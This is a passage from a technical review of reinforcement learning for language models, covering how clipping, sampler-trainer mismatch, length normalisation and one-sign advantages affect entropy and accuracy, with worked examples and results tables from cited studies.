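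Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, which typically takes effect at 0.8 and 1.2 times a token's old probability. The slides for a talk on the work, *Spurious Rewards* (2025), give the example of a token whose old probability is 0.85. Its limits are 0.68 and 1.02, and no probability can reach 1.02. Random positive advantages can therefore raise its probability without being clipped, while random negative ones stop lowering it at 0.68, so the average push is upwards. A token with an old probability of 0.05 can be clipped in both directions, at 0.04 and 0.06.

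On this account, clipping strengthens the policy's existing habits, and benchmark scores improve if those habits help. Qwen2.5-Math often solves problems by writing Python code without running it, and it does better when it writes code. During training on uninformative rewards, the share of responses that used code rose from 65% to over 90%. The same rewards often failed to help Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, results varied more between runs, with little or no improvement on average.

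Oertell, Zhan and colleagues also found that the effect of random rewards depends on the algorithm. On the same kind of model, RLOO and another method that follows the true gradient left accuracy flat. PPO and GRPO changed it considerably, with GRPO raising it with one seed and lowering it with another. In a bandit with two equally good arms, GRPO favoured whichever arm the policy was more likely to choose at the start, but REINFORCE did not.

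The two limits have opposite effects on entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability. An update tends to change a rare token's probability by a larger proportion, so rare tokens reach the limits sooner. The upper limit stops them from gaining more probability, which concentrates the policy, while the lower limit stops them from losing more, which keeps it varied. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, derive this for policies that put most of their probability on a few tokens, as language models do. They also show that when rewards are random, the entropy change comes only from clipping, to first order in the step size. They interpret the benchmark gains as a result of lower entropy.

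### Is clipping the cause of the gains?

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this explanation. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards with the same main settings as Shao and colleagues and found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. Without clipping, accuracy often rose even though entropy also rose, so improvement did not depend on lower entropy. Entropy fell with clipping, and accuracy sometimes fell too.

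They also calculate that the ordinary update is at least 17 times as large as the clipping correction. This argument is weaker than the experiment because it compares average magnitudes. Under random rewards, the ordinary updates cancel on average but the clipping correction may not, so a small correction could accumulate over many steps. The experiments also conflict, since neither Shao and colleagues nor Oertell and colleagues found an average gain without clipping.

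Chen and colleagues propose that stronger models benefit from random rewards because the rewards damage them less. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model, rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of training without clipping, so the gains are not unique to one model family. Its gradients exploded at around step 150. It also improved with clipping, while the weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not improve as much.

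However, their formula does not explain an improvement. For a group of $G$ responses with $n_c$ right answers, they define damage as the total centred reward that right answers would earn under correct labels, minus the total those answers earn under random labels. The expected damage is $n_c(G - n_c)/G$, which equals the total under correct labels. Random rewards therefore remove the whole signal on average, for both strong and weak models. The expected damage is also the same whether 4 or 12 of 16 answers are right.

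*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports experimental evidence against the same explanation. Two checkpoints of OLMo 2 were trained on identical stored responses with identical random rewards, so the same right and wrong answers were rewarded in both runs. One checkpoint still gained more on average than the other, and its results varied more. Some of the effect must therefore depend on the model being trained, not just on the quality of the responses.

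Another explanation is that Qwen2.5 had already seen the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested random and deliberately wrong rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of unreliable rewards, reports its finding that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorised, only correct rewards gave steady gains. Memorisation could explain why training with random rewards helps on MATH-500, because any push towards the policy's existing habits would also bring out remembered answers, but it does not explain what produces the push.

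*Checking the Checkers* treats the cause as unresolved because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. The range of training prompts may also matter. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that random rewards can improve performance on a narrow set of prompts if the model already gives the correct answers a high probability. Over a broad set, random rewards raised entropy and made the model worse.

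## Does subtracting the group mean stop the drift?

Subtracting the group mean shrinks the drift caused by a mismatch between sampler and trainer, but does not remove it. The drift at each token is proportional to the expected advantage at that point in the response, while centring only makes the advantages of whole responses sum to zero. The expected advantage is still positive after a promising opening and negative after a flawed one. Many training programs also sum the loss over tokens, which gives long responses more weight, so advantages that sum to zero across responses no longer cancel in the loss.

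### After a good or a bad opening

Suppose half of the responses to a prompt have a good opening and succeed 90% of the time, while the other half have a bad opening and succeed 10% of the time. The mean reward is 0.5, so the expected advantage is +0.4 after the good opening and −0.4 after the bad one. If the sampler gives some later token a probability of 0.7 and the trainer gives it 0.6, the drift changes the token's logit by 0.1 times the expected advantage, which is +0.04 after the good opening and −0.04 after the bad one. This happens even if the token doesn't affect whether the answer is right.

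Without centring, rewards of 1 and 0 would produce drifts of +0.09 and +0.01, so centring removes the shared level but not the difference between the openings. Marek and Ryabinin describe the remaining drift as a pull towards the sampler after promising openings and a push away from it after flawed ones.

The pull and the push could still cancel in the parameters that all positions share if the mismatch were equally large everywhere. In *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026) construct a case where the mismatch is uneven. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic checker.) Each response has two tokens. The first picks one of two branches with equal probability, and only the first branch earns a reward. The two options for the second token have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 on the rewarded branch,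 and 0.99 and 0.01 on the other. The sampler always takes the likelier option, so it departs from the trainer much more on the rewarded branch. All responses have the same length and the advantages sum to zero, yet the average update makes the policy more deterministic, because the positive advantages fall where the mismatch is larger.

### Longer responses count for more

Now take a right response of 100 tokens and a wrong one of 300. With rewards of 1 and 0, the group mean is 0.5 and the advantages are +0.5 and −0.5. Every token carries the advantage of its response, so the average advantage over the 400 tokens is

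$$N = \frac{\sum_i L_i A_i}{\sum_i L_i} = \frac{100 \times 0.5 - 300 \times 0.5}{400} = -0.25,$$

where $L_i$ is the length of response $i$. Wang and colleagues call $N$ the token-weighted net advantage. To the drift, this group looks like one in which every token has a constant reward of −0.25. With a group mean as the baseline, $N$ equals the covariance between reward and length divided by the mean length, so it is negative when wrong responses are longer and positive when right ones are.

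Wrong responses are often longer than correct ones in mathematics. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found this when training Qwen3-1.7B-Base with GRPO. Worse responses can be shorter in other tasks. In *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026), a model lists the objects in crowded images. A response that finds about 500 of them can exceed 30,000 tokens, while a poor response that stops early may be a tenth as long.

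The imbalance is visible in ordinary training logs. When the importance ratio is 1, the policy-gradient loss averaged over tokens is $-N$. In *Balanced Aggregation*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on two sets of mathematics problems, where wrong responses were longer. The loss stayed far above zero when they averaged over all tokens in the group, but close to zero under two other rules that balance right and wrong responses.

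A non-zero $N$ is not in itself an error. The score of a response is the sum of its tokens' scores, so REINFORCE requires equal weight for every token, and a constant advantage has no effect on average when training is on-policy. The imbalance matters mainly when the sampler and the trainer differ, although Huang and colleagues treat it as a bias in its own right.

One way to make $N$ zero is to use the length-weighted mean reward as the baseline, which Hao and colleagues proposed to reduce variance. In the example, this baseline is $(100 \times 1 + 300 \times 0)/400 = 0.25$. The advantages become 0.75 and −0.25, which cancel when weighted by length because 100 × 0.75 equals 300 × 0.25. *LegalOne* (2026), which describes a family of models for legal reasoning, uses the same baseline on the ground that the plain mean penalises long wrong answers too heavily.

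This baseline has a small cost of its own. If $b_{-i}$ is the length-weighted mean of the other responses and $\Lambda$ their total length, then

$$r_i - b = \frac{\Lambda}{L_i + \Lambda}\,(r_i - b_{-i}).$$

With the plain group mean, the factor is the same for every response, which is harmless. Here the factor is smaller for longer responses, which slightly distorts the expected gradient even on-policy. The distortion shrinks as the group grows.

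Another way is to average the loss within each response before averaging over responses, as the original GRPO does. Each response then has the same total weight and $N$ is zero, but a token in a 300-token response counts a third as much as one in a 100-token response. As a compromise, Huang and colleagues propose averaging over all the tokens of the right responses and, separately, over all the tokens of the wrong ones, then weighting each average by its number of responses. At the end of training, this rule had the highest accuracy in three of four combinations of model and dataset, beating the next best rule by 0.3 to 2.1 percentage points. In the fourth, GRPO's rule was ahead by 0.2 points.

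### Truncated sampling and entropy

Wang and colleagues studied a mismatch that engineers introduce on purpose. Programs that generate text often exclude unlikely tokens because these tend to derail a response. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most likely tokens at each position, and top-p sampling keeps the shortest list of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. The sampler then rescales the kept probabilities to sum to one. The temperature $T$ divides the logits, so a value below 1 favours likely tokens further and a value above 1 evens out the probabilities. If the trainer computes the gradient from its full distribution without applying these settings, the two copies assign different probabilities even when their parameters and arithmetic are identical.

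The effect shows up in the policy's entropy, $H = -\sum_v \pi_v \log \pi_v$, measured in nats for the natural logarithm. Low entropy means the policy has stopped sampling alternatives, and very high entropy means its text is degenerating into noise.

Suppose the trainer gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the sampler keeps only the top two, at 0.667 and 0.333. A constant advantage $c$ changes the logits on average by $\eta c$ times the sampler's probabilities minus the trainer's, which is (0.067, 0.033, −0.1). If $c$ is positive, the third token's logit falls, because the sampler never draws that token and every draw of another token pushes its logit down. If $c$ is negative, those same draws push it up. For small steps, the trainer's entropy changes by about $-0.026\,\eta c$.

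The direction is the same for a whole class of samplers. Wang and colleagues call a sampler $\mu$ sharper than the policy $\pi$ if the ratio $\mu_v/\pi_v$ never falls as tokens become more probable, and flatter if it never rises. Top-k, top-p and temperatures below 1 are sharper, and temperatures above 1 are flatter. The average entropy change at one position is, to first order,

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[\Delta H] = -\eta\, c\, \delta, \qquad \delta = \mathbb{E}_\mu[u] - \mathbb{E}_\pi[u], \qquad u_v = \pi_v(\log \pi_v + H).$$

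Under their sign law, $\delta$ is positive for every sharper sampler and negative for every flatter one, unless the policy is uniform or the two distributions are equal. A positive constant shift therefore lowers entropy under a sharper sampler and raises it under a flatter one, and a negative shift does the opposite.

The proof starts with truncation. $u_v$ is positive for tokens with probability above $e^{-H}$ and negative for those below, so its average over the kept tokens always exceeds its average over the discarded ones. Any sharper sampler is a mixture of such truncations, and $\delta$ is linear in the sampler, so $\delta$ has the same sign for any sharper sampler as it does for truncation.

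The law does not cover every mismatch. Sampling at a temperature above 1 and then truncating gives a distribution that is neither sharper nor flatter, and rounding errors need not vary with token probability. For stale weights, Wang and colleagues found that the effect has no fixed sign, because it depends on how entropy has recently been changing.

### Masking or failing responses that run too long

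Training runs limit response length, and a response that reaches the limit has no final answer to check. Some recipes count it as a failure and give it a reward of 0. Others mask it (leave it out of the loss), though its reward of 0 may still enter the group mean.

This choice can reverse the sign of $N$. If the 300-token response in the example reached the limit and counts as a failure, $N$ is −0.25. If the program masks that response, the only response left in the loss has an advantage of +0.5, so $N$ is +0.5. Removing the masked response before computing the mean would avoid this reversal.

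Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B on mathematics problems for 15 steps, with eight responses per problem and a limit of 2,048 tokens per response. About 30% of responses reached the limit. The truncated sampler used top-k with $k = 20$ and then top-p with $p = 0.95$. $N$ averaged +0.30 with masking and −0.08 when responses that reached the limit counted as failures. They also combined the length-weighted baseline with counting these responses as failures. The table shows how fast entropy changed on a fixed set of responses, in thousandths of a nat per step.

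| Sampler | Masked | Failed | Failed, length-weighted baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated | −9.4 | +11.9 | +2.4 |
| Temperature 1.2 | +21.5 | −11.6 | −6.6 |
| Exact (full distribution, temperature 1) | −0.4 | −1.1 | −1.0 |
| Truncated, and trainer uses the same kept tokens | +0.1 | −0.7 | −0.3 |

The signs in the first two rows reverse as the law predicts, and the differences nearly vanish when the two copies use the same distribution. In a further test, Wang and colleagues shifted all the advantages in each group by a multiple of that group's $N$ and changed nothing else. The entropy slope fell by 0.107 nats per step for each unit of $N$ under truncation, but did not depend measurably on $N$ under exact sampling.

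The size of the effect varies between models. On OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, the gap between masking and failing had the same sign but was about an eighth as large, although the calculated drift was similar.

### Why importance ratios leave 98% of the drift

Importance ratios cancelled the drift in the previous section's two-token example, but they barely help here. When Wang and colleagues weighted each token by its exact ratio, the difference between masking and failing shrank by only 2%.

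In the three-token example, the ratio is 0.6/0.667 = 0.9 for the first token and 0.3/0.333 = 0.9 for the second. It is the same for every token the sampler can draw, and equals the total probability that truncation keeps. The ratio therefore multiplies the drift by 0.9 without changing its direction. Cancelling the drift would require samples of the third token, which the sampler never draws. In the 2B runs, truncation kept about 99% of the probability on average, so the ratios were close to 1.

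PPO's clipping made the problem worse. With four clipped updates per batch, the gap between masking and failing grew sevenfold per batch, or about 1.7 times per update. The effective remedy is to rescale the trainer's probabilities over the tokens the sampler kept. Wang and colleagues prove that, for truncated sampling, this is the same as the score centring described in the previous section.

### Effect on accuracy

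Entropy can change without affecting how many problems a model solves. To measure accuracy, Wang and colleagues used a 9-billion-parameter reasoning model, MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B. They started from step 20 of an earlier run that used truncated sampling and no correction, then trained for ten more steps with four random seeds per setting. Responses over the length limit counted as failures, and long finished responses received a penalty. Accuracy on 300 held-out problems was 78.7% at the start.

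| Sampler and correction | Accuracy after ten steps | Entropy change (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated, none | 75.3% | +0.215 |
| Truncated, length-weighted baseline | 83.5% | +0.016 |
| Truncated, trainer uses the same kept tokens | 84.2% | +0.035 |
| Exact, none | 84.0% | +0.007 |
| Exact, length-weighted baseline | 84.2% | +0.009 |

The baseline gained 8.2 percentage points under truncation (95% interval 4.2 to 12.1), and correcting the trainer gained 8.8 (95% interval 2.6 to 15.1). Both gains were positive in every seed. Under exact sampling, the baseline made a difference of only 0.2 points. This fits with the small differences Hao and colleagues reported between the length-weighted baseline and GRPO, and suggests that the baseline helps mainly by correcting for mismatch.

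The gains may be specific to this starting point. The earlier run had already drifted for 20 steps without correction, so part of the improvement may be recovery from that drift. Truncation without correction also appears to be uncommon. Among 55 public reports and recipes that disclose their training sampler, Wang and colleagues found 7 with an uncorrected truncation or temperature. Most reports on large models don't disclose the sampler.

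### Why the length-weighted baseline only delays the problem

Setting $N$ to zero removes the drift that comes from length, but not the drift that comes from good and bad openings. In these runs, failed responses passed through positions where the policy was less confident and truncation discarded more probability. Negative advantages therefore fell where the mismatch was largest, which raised entropy. On three batches from the 9B model, the drift from openings made up 22% to 34% of the total when over-length responses counted as failures.

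The drift can grow, because the mismatch between the sampler and the policy depends on the policy. Wang and colleagues solve a simplified case in which $k$ likely tokens share one probability, the rest share a lower one, and the sampler keeps the top $k$. If $x$ is the total probability of the discarded tokens, a constant advantage $c$ changes it at a rate proportional to $-c\,x^2(1-x)$. When $c$ is negative, $x$ rises, accelerating until it reaches two thirds. When $c$ is positive, $x$ falls ever more slowly, roughly as $1/t$. The push away from the sampler at bad openings therefore eventually outweighs the pull towards it at good ones.

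Longer runs of the 2B model show this happening. Entropy started at 0.30 nats and accuracy at about 45%.

| Setting | Accuracy at step 25 | Step 50 | Step 100 | Final entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 28% | 0% | stopped | 4.4–5.5 |
| Failed, length-weighted baseline | 56% | 23% | 22% | 4.5–6.5 |
| Masked | 65% | 65% | 65% | 0.07 |
| Failed, gap-weighted baseline | 63% | 67% | 69% | 0.20–0.29 |
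| Failed, trainer uses the same kept tokens | 56% | 62% | 69% | 0.21–0.26 |
| Failed, length-weighted baseline, exact sampling | 58% | 66% | 70% | 0.22–0.26 |

Entropy passed 0.5 nats at step 17 when long responses counted as failures. The length-weighted baseline delayed this explosion to step 34 or 35. Masking instead lowered entropy, without a comparable loss of accuracy within 100 steps.

The gap-weighted baseline is a mean reward in which each response is weighted by its length times its average $\delta$. With this baseline, the effects of the two parts of the drift on entropy cancel to first order. Wang and colleagues recompute the baseline at every step. They also tried adding a fixed constant to the advantages. A constant of 0.05 lowered entropy at first, but it rose again before step 100, while 0.13 kept it low throughout. A fixed constant therefore needs tuning, and 100 steps are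 too few to show whether even 0.13 would keep entropy low in a longer run.

High entropy alone did not start the feedback. Wang and colleagues raised the initial entropy from 0.30 to 0.40 by dividing the logits by 1.2, then trained with the length-weighted baseline. Entropy kept rising under truncation but returned to about 0.30 under exact sampling.

### Dividing by length creates drift even on-policy

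Averaging the loss within each response also makes $N$ zero, but it breaks the rule that a constant reward has no average effect on-policy. The expected score is zero, but the expected score divided by length is not:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{L}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\Big] = \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{L}\Big].$$

A positive constant reward therefore moves the policy towards short responses, which have a high $1/L$, and a negative constant moves it towards long ones. If two responses of 1 and 100 tokens are equally likely and both earn a reward of 1, the average update raises the short one's logit by about 0.25 times the step size and lowers the long one's by the same amount. Centring stops this particular drift, since both advantages become zero. With this loss, a baseline changes the direction of the average update as well as its noise.

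When rewards differ, the update can point in the wrong direction even if the exact mean reward is subtracted. *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates* (Schwab, 2026) gives an example with three possible responses.

| Response | Probability | Reward | Length | Advantage | Advantage ÷ length | Average logit change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 0.1 | 0 | 100 | −0.9 | −0.009 | −0.0019 |
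| Short success | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.0090 |
| Long success | 0.8 | 1 | 100 | +0.1 | +0.001 | −0.0071 |

The long success's logit falls more than the failure's because the short success receives most of the update's weight. After the softmax, these changes raise the probability of failure. Collecting more samples does not help, since this is the average update.

In this example, the reversal happens only when the long responses are at least about 33 times as long as the short one. Schwab also shows that lengths must vary among the successes or among the failures for the reversal to occur, so a difference in length between successes and failures is not enough. Across a grid of 1,176 policies with the same three kinds of response, the update pointed the wrong way for 13% of policies when the long responses had 100 tokens, and for none when they had 10 or fewer.

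An update that starts in the wrong direction can still produce a better final policy. Schwab simulated a small decision process with 27 request-path combinations and an initial average reward of 0.855. After 512 samples, the update that divided by length had lowered the reward by 0.004, while the ordinary update had raised it by 0.021. After 8,192 samples, the reward was 0.971 with the length-divided update and 0.955 with the ordinary one. Neither test involved a language model. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the length bias has little effect in GRPO because the contributions of right and wrong responses roughly balance.

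Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, avoids the problem by dividing the summed loss by a fixed constant, so a constant reward again has no average effect on-policy. *Falcon Perception-HD* uses this method because dividing by length would favour short responses that miss most of the objects. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that Dr. GRPO's changes, which also include dropping the standard deviation, increase the variance of the gradient. Dividing by the total number of tokens in the group is almost equivalent to dividing by a fixed constant. However, the total is smaller when the group contains short responses, so a positive constant reward still favours them slightly, by an amount that shrinks in proportion to $1/G$.

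With a fixed constant, however, long responses regain their larger weight in the update. If the sampler and trainer also differ, subtracting the group mean leaves a non-zero $N$, and the drift returns unless the trainer corrects the mismatch.

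## What does a model learn from rewards of one sign only?

Some training recipes deliberately use advantages of only one sign. Suppose an automatic checker gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With no baseline, these rewards are the advantages, so only right answers contribute to the update. Subtracting 1 from every reward changes the advantages to 0 and −1, so only wrong answers contribute. Positive-only and negative-only training are therefore the same algorithm with baselines of 0 and 1. Centring uses the accuracy on the prompt as its baseline, which lies between the two.

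On-policy, positive-only and negative-only training have the same average update as centring, because raising the probability of a right answer is the same goal as lowering the probability of a wrong one. Their updates differ in variance, which is roughly proportional to the share of responses with a non-zero advantage if the score vectors of right and wrong responses have similar lengths. Positive-only training therefore has about three times the variance of negative-only training at 75% accuracy, but about a ninth of it at 10% accuracy.

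### Positive-only training as filtered fine-tuning

With rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline, the update is the sum of the scores (gradients of log-probability) of the correct responses. Supervised fine-tuning on only the correct responses gives the same update. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) places several established methods in this category, including STaR and ReST, which sample solutions from a model, keep the good ones and fine-tune on them.

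The two procedures can still differ in how often the policy generates new responses. Suppose a fixed sampler produces one right answer with probability 0.3, another with probability 0.1, and wrong answers the rest of the time. Fine-tuning on its right answers moves the policy towards producing them with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, and stops there. The policy can't diverge, but at best it copies the sampler's successes. In online training, the policy keeps generating new responses, so random drift can change the balance between the two right answers. Committal behaviour can then reinforce whichever one gets ahead.

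### How each sign affects the other answers

By the softmax rule, rewarding one answer lowers every other logit in proportion to its own answer's probability, and a penalty raises them in the same proportion. The probabilities also depend on the sum in the softmax's denominator. After the policy samples answer $a$, the log-probability of another answer $k$ changes, to first order, by

$$\Delta \log \pi_k \approx \eta A\,\Big(\sum_j \pi_j^2 - \pi_k - \pi_a\Big).$$

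The table applies this rule to four answers after a penalty of −1. It shows the relative change in each answer's probability, in units of the step size. A reward of +1 would reverse the sign of every change.

| Probability before | Penalty on the 0.6 answer | Penalty on the 0.08 answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.26 | +0.22 |
| 0.3 | +0.44 | −0.08 |
| 0.08 | +0.22 | −1.30 |
| 0.02 | +0.16 | −0.36 |

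Penalising the most common answer raises the probability of every alternative, and the most likely alternative gains the most. Penalising a rare answer raises the probability of only the most common answer. The other two answers become less likely even though their logits rise, because the most common answer's logit rises much more. A penalty therefore preserves variety when the most common answer is wrong, but can reduce it when the wrong answer was already rare.

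A reward makes the policy sample an answer more often, which leads to further rewards. In online training, penalties die out as the mistake disappears, because each penalty makes the policy sample it less often.

### Training on right answers only or wrong answers only

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on its right responses and another only on its wrong ones. They used eight responses to each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a set of competition problems. They had to turn off advantage normalisation because centring a constant reward of 1 or −1 would have made every advantage zero.

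The table gives pass@1 and pass@256 in per cent. Pass@$k$ is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is right, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and pass@256 indicates whether the model still produces a right answer occasionally.

| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 | AIME 2025, 1 | AIME 2025, 256 | AMC 2023, 1 | AMC 2023, 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
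| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| Both, right answers at weight 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

All the methods improved single-attempt accuracy by similar amounts. With many attempts, the model trained only on right answers did worse than the untrained model, and on MATH this began at four attempts. The model trained only on wrong answers matched or beat the untrained model throughout. The MATH results are the most reliable, because AIME 2025 has only 30 questions and each is worth 3.3 points.

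Zhu and colleagues also trained and evaluated a second model, Qwen3-4B, with its thinking mode switched off. Training on wrong answers raised its MATH accuracy to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it reaches with thinking on. Training on right answers did not improve its accuracy.

Training on penalties alone has the same average on-policy gradient as training on rewards alone, which makes it less surprising that penalties alone improve accuracy. It is harder to explain why the two affect variety so differently. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to the softmax rule, under which penalties hardly change tokens whose probability is already close to one, shift probability to alternatives that were already likely, and stop once the model no longer makes the mistake. But this describes the response to a single sample, and the effects of the two signs are the same when averaged over the policy's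 samples.

The difference must come from something that this average leaves out. The experiment does not separate three possible causes: noise, clipping and division by response length. The model was right more than half the time, so training on right answers had the higher variance, and random drift tends to concentrate the policy on fewer answers. Clipping could matter because Zhu and colleagues divided each batch of 1,024 prompts into mini-batches of 256, so the policy had already changed by the later steps. With only positive advantages, only PPO's upper limit can take effect, and Park and colleagues found that this limit lowers entropy, while the lower limit raises it. Entropy did fall quickly in training on right answers and stayed near its original level in training on wrong ones. The loss used by Zhu and colleagues also divides by response length, which favours short responses when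 all advantages are positive and long ones when all are negative.

Accuracy declined noticeably when Zhu and colleagues continued negative-only training for hundreds of gradient steps, but not when they kept the right answers at a tenth of their usual weight. *Know What You Know* (2026) restricts negative-only training to groups with no right answer. It gives every response in those groups an advantage of −1, multiplied by a weight based on the model's entropy.

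### Later tests with other tasks and models

*Mirage or Method?* (2025) repeated the comparison on tasks where the model was already strong and on tasks where it was weak. Where it was strong, training on only right answers or only wrong answers achieved most of the gain from using all responses. On logic puzzles where it was weak, training on only right answers did consistently better.

This fits the higher variance of negative-only training when most answers are wrong. It also fits the explanation by Zhu and colleagues, because a penalty can only shift probability to alternatives that the model already gives appreciable probability, and a weak model's alternatives are often wrong too.

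*ReNIO* (2026) found that training on wrong responses worked better than training on right ones in mathematics. Training on wrong responses also led to longer responses with more signs of checking and revision. However, the paper used on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model guides the student on the student's own responses. The student can learn from the teacher's corrections to a wrong response, so the result doesn't show what penalties alone would do.

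### When penalties lower the probability of right answers

A right and a wrong response to the same problem often share most of their steps. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the problem asks how many odd primes are below 30. The wrong response lists the primes correctly but stops its list of odd numbers at 27, so 29 is missing when it combines the lists. GRPO gives every token in this response the same negative advantage, including those in the correct steps.

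Deng and colleagues trained a model for one GRPO step on a single question with eight responses, some right and some wrong. They recorded how much the log-probability of the right responses changed, then reset the model before the next question. The log-probability hardly rose for some questions and fell for others. When they set the negative advantages to zero, it rose much more, often several times as much for the questions where it had risen least.

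They traced the problem to the network's shared parameters. Penalising a wrong response tends to lower the probability of a right one more when their internal representations are closer. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the analysis to models that call search tools and adds that wrong responses do more harm when the policy assigns them low probability. The softmax rule is consistent with this, since a penalty changes a rare answer's logit more than a common one's.

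However, leaving out the penalties did not improve accuracy. Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH and averaged its accuracy over five benchmarks. The model reached 41.1% with GRPO and 39.8% when trained on right answers only. So a larger rise in the probability of the sampled right responses does not necessarily make the model more accurate.

The paper's own method keeps the penalties but weakens them on tokens where they would make correct responses less likely. It reached 41.9%. Across five combinations of model and training set, it beat GRPO by 0.8 to 2.4 points. The smallest gain comes mostly from one more correct answer on AIME 2024.

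Wrong responses that resemble right ones can also be the most useful. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) trains a separate model to write negative examples, which are coherent solutions with wrong conclusions. These examples improved results on three models, while simpler ways of choosing negatives often did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning. In *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026), adding wrong responses from a stronger model raised average accuracy by 1.64 points when their reward was 0.1, but by only 0.03 when it was 0. That comparison used one random seed. One negative per prompt raised accuracy by 1.40 points, and a second reduced it by 0.45.

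These results are compatible with those of Deng and colleagues. A nearly right response shows exactly where the model goes wrong, but a uniform penalty also applies to the steps the model should keep.

### Why penalties can run away on fixed data

In online training, the penalties eventually stop because the policy no longer produces the penalised response. If the response comes from a stored dataset, the penalties continue. Training then minimises the response's log-probability, which falls without limit as the probability approaches zero.

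Under the softmax rule, each update changes the logit of the stored answer $a$ in proportion to $1 - \pi_a$. When the advantage is positive, $\pi_a$ approaches 1 and the steps shrink. When it is negative, $\pi_a$ approaches 0 and the steps grow to their full size, so the logit keeps falling. With two equally likely answers and a step size of 0.1, a hundred rewards for the same answer raise its probability from 0.5 to about 0.95, while a hundred penalties lower it to about 6 in a billion. A language model uses the same parameters for everything it writes, so such changes can ruin other outputs too.

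Even when centring makes the advantages in a group of stored responses sum to zero, the steps from right responses shrink as training continues, while those from wrong responses do not. *ASymPO* (2026) describes a similar imbalance in the loss when responses come from an older policy.

Le Roux and colleagues demonstrated the runaway by training Llama 3 8B on a fixed set of GSM8K solutions, with rewards of 1 and −1 and no correction for the age of the data. Accuracy rose, then collapsed, and by the end most of the model's output was degenerate. Training on the correct solutions alone was stable. This agrees with the offline runs by Marek and Ryabinin.

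### Treating the two signs differently

Le Roux and colleagues proposed a method that trains on wrong responses while limiting the penalties. A right response gets the ordinary fine-tuning update. For a wrong response, they multiply the update by the importance ratio, capped at 1. If the policy has become ten times less likely than the sampler to produce that response, the penalty has a tenth of its original strength. The penalty therefore fades as the response becomes less likely, as it would in online training. They leave the ratio out for right responses because it would slow learning when the policy gives a good response too little probability.

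This method stayed stable on GSM8K and reached substantially higher accuracy than training on right answers alone. Uncapped importance ratios worked equally well in the standard setup. But when 60% of the data was wrong and the limit on gradient size was much looser, uncapped ratios made the model worse than before training, while capped ratios still improved it.

On fixed data, the baseline determines how much right and wrong answers count. With rewards of 1 and −1 and a baseline $c$, a right answer has weight $1-c$ and a wrong one has weight $1+c$. If a fraction $p$ of the data is right, its effective share of the total weight is

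$$\tilde p = \frac{p\,(1-c)}{p\,(1-c) + (1-p)(1+c)}.$$

When right answers earn +1 and wrong answers earn −1, the baseline determines what share of the total weight goes to right answers. A baseline of −1 makes this share 100%, which is filtered fine-tuning, or training on right answers only. Subtracting the mean reward, $2p-1$, where $p$ is the fraction of right answers, always makes it 50%. Le Roux and colleagues varied the baseline on two datasets of 50,000 responses, one with 10% right answers and the other with 50%. In both, accuracy peaked at a share of about 10% to 20% and fell markedly above 50%. The best baseline was higher than the mean reward and gave wrong answers more than half of the total weight.

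### Lowering the baseline for stale data

*Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues, 2025) recommends the opposite. It studies REINFORCE with an adjustable baseline $V$, trained on data from another policy without importance ratios. It proves that the policy improves if $V$ is no higher than the expected reward, and concludes that off-policy training should give more weight to successes than to failures.

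For language models, this means subtracting slightly less than the group mean. With an accuracy of 50%, lowering the baseline by 0.1 changes the advantages from ±0.5 to +0.6 and −0.4. In general, lowering it by $\beta$ splits the update into two parts:

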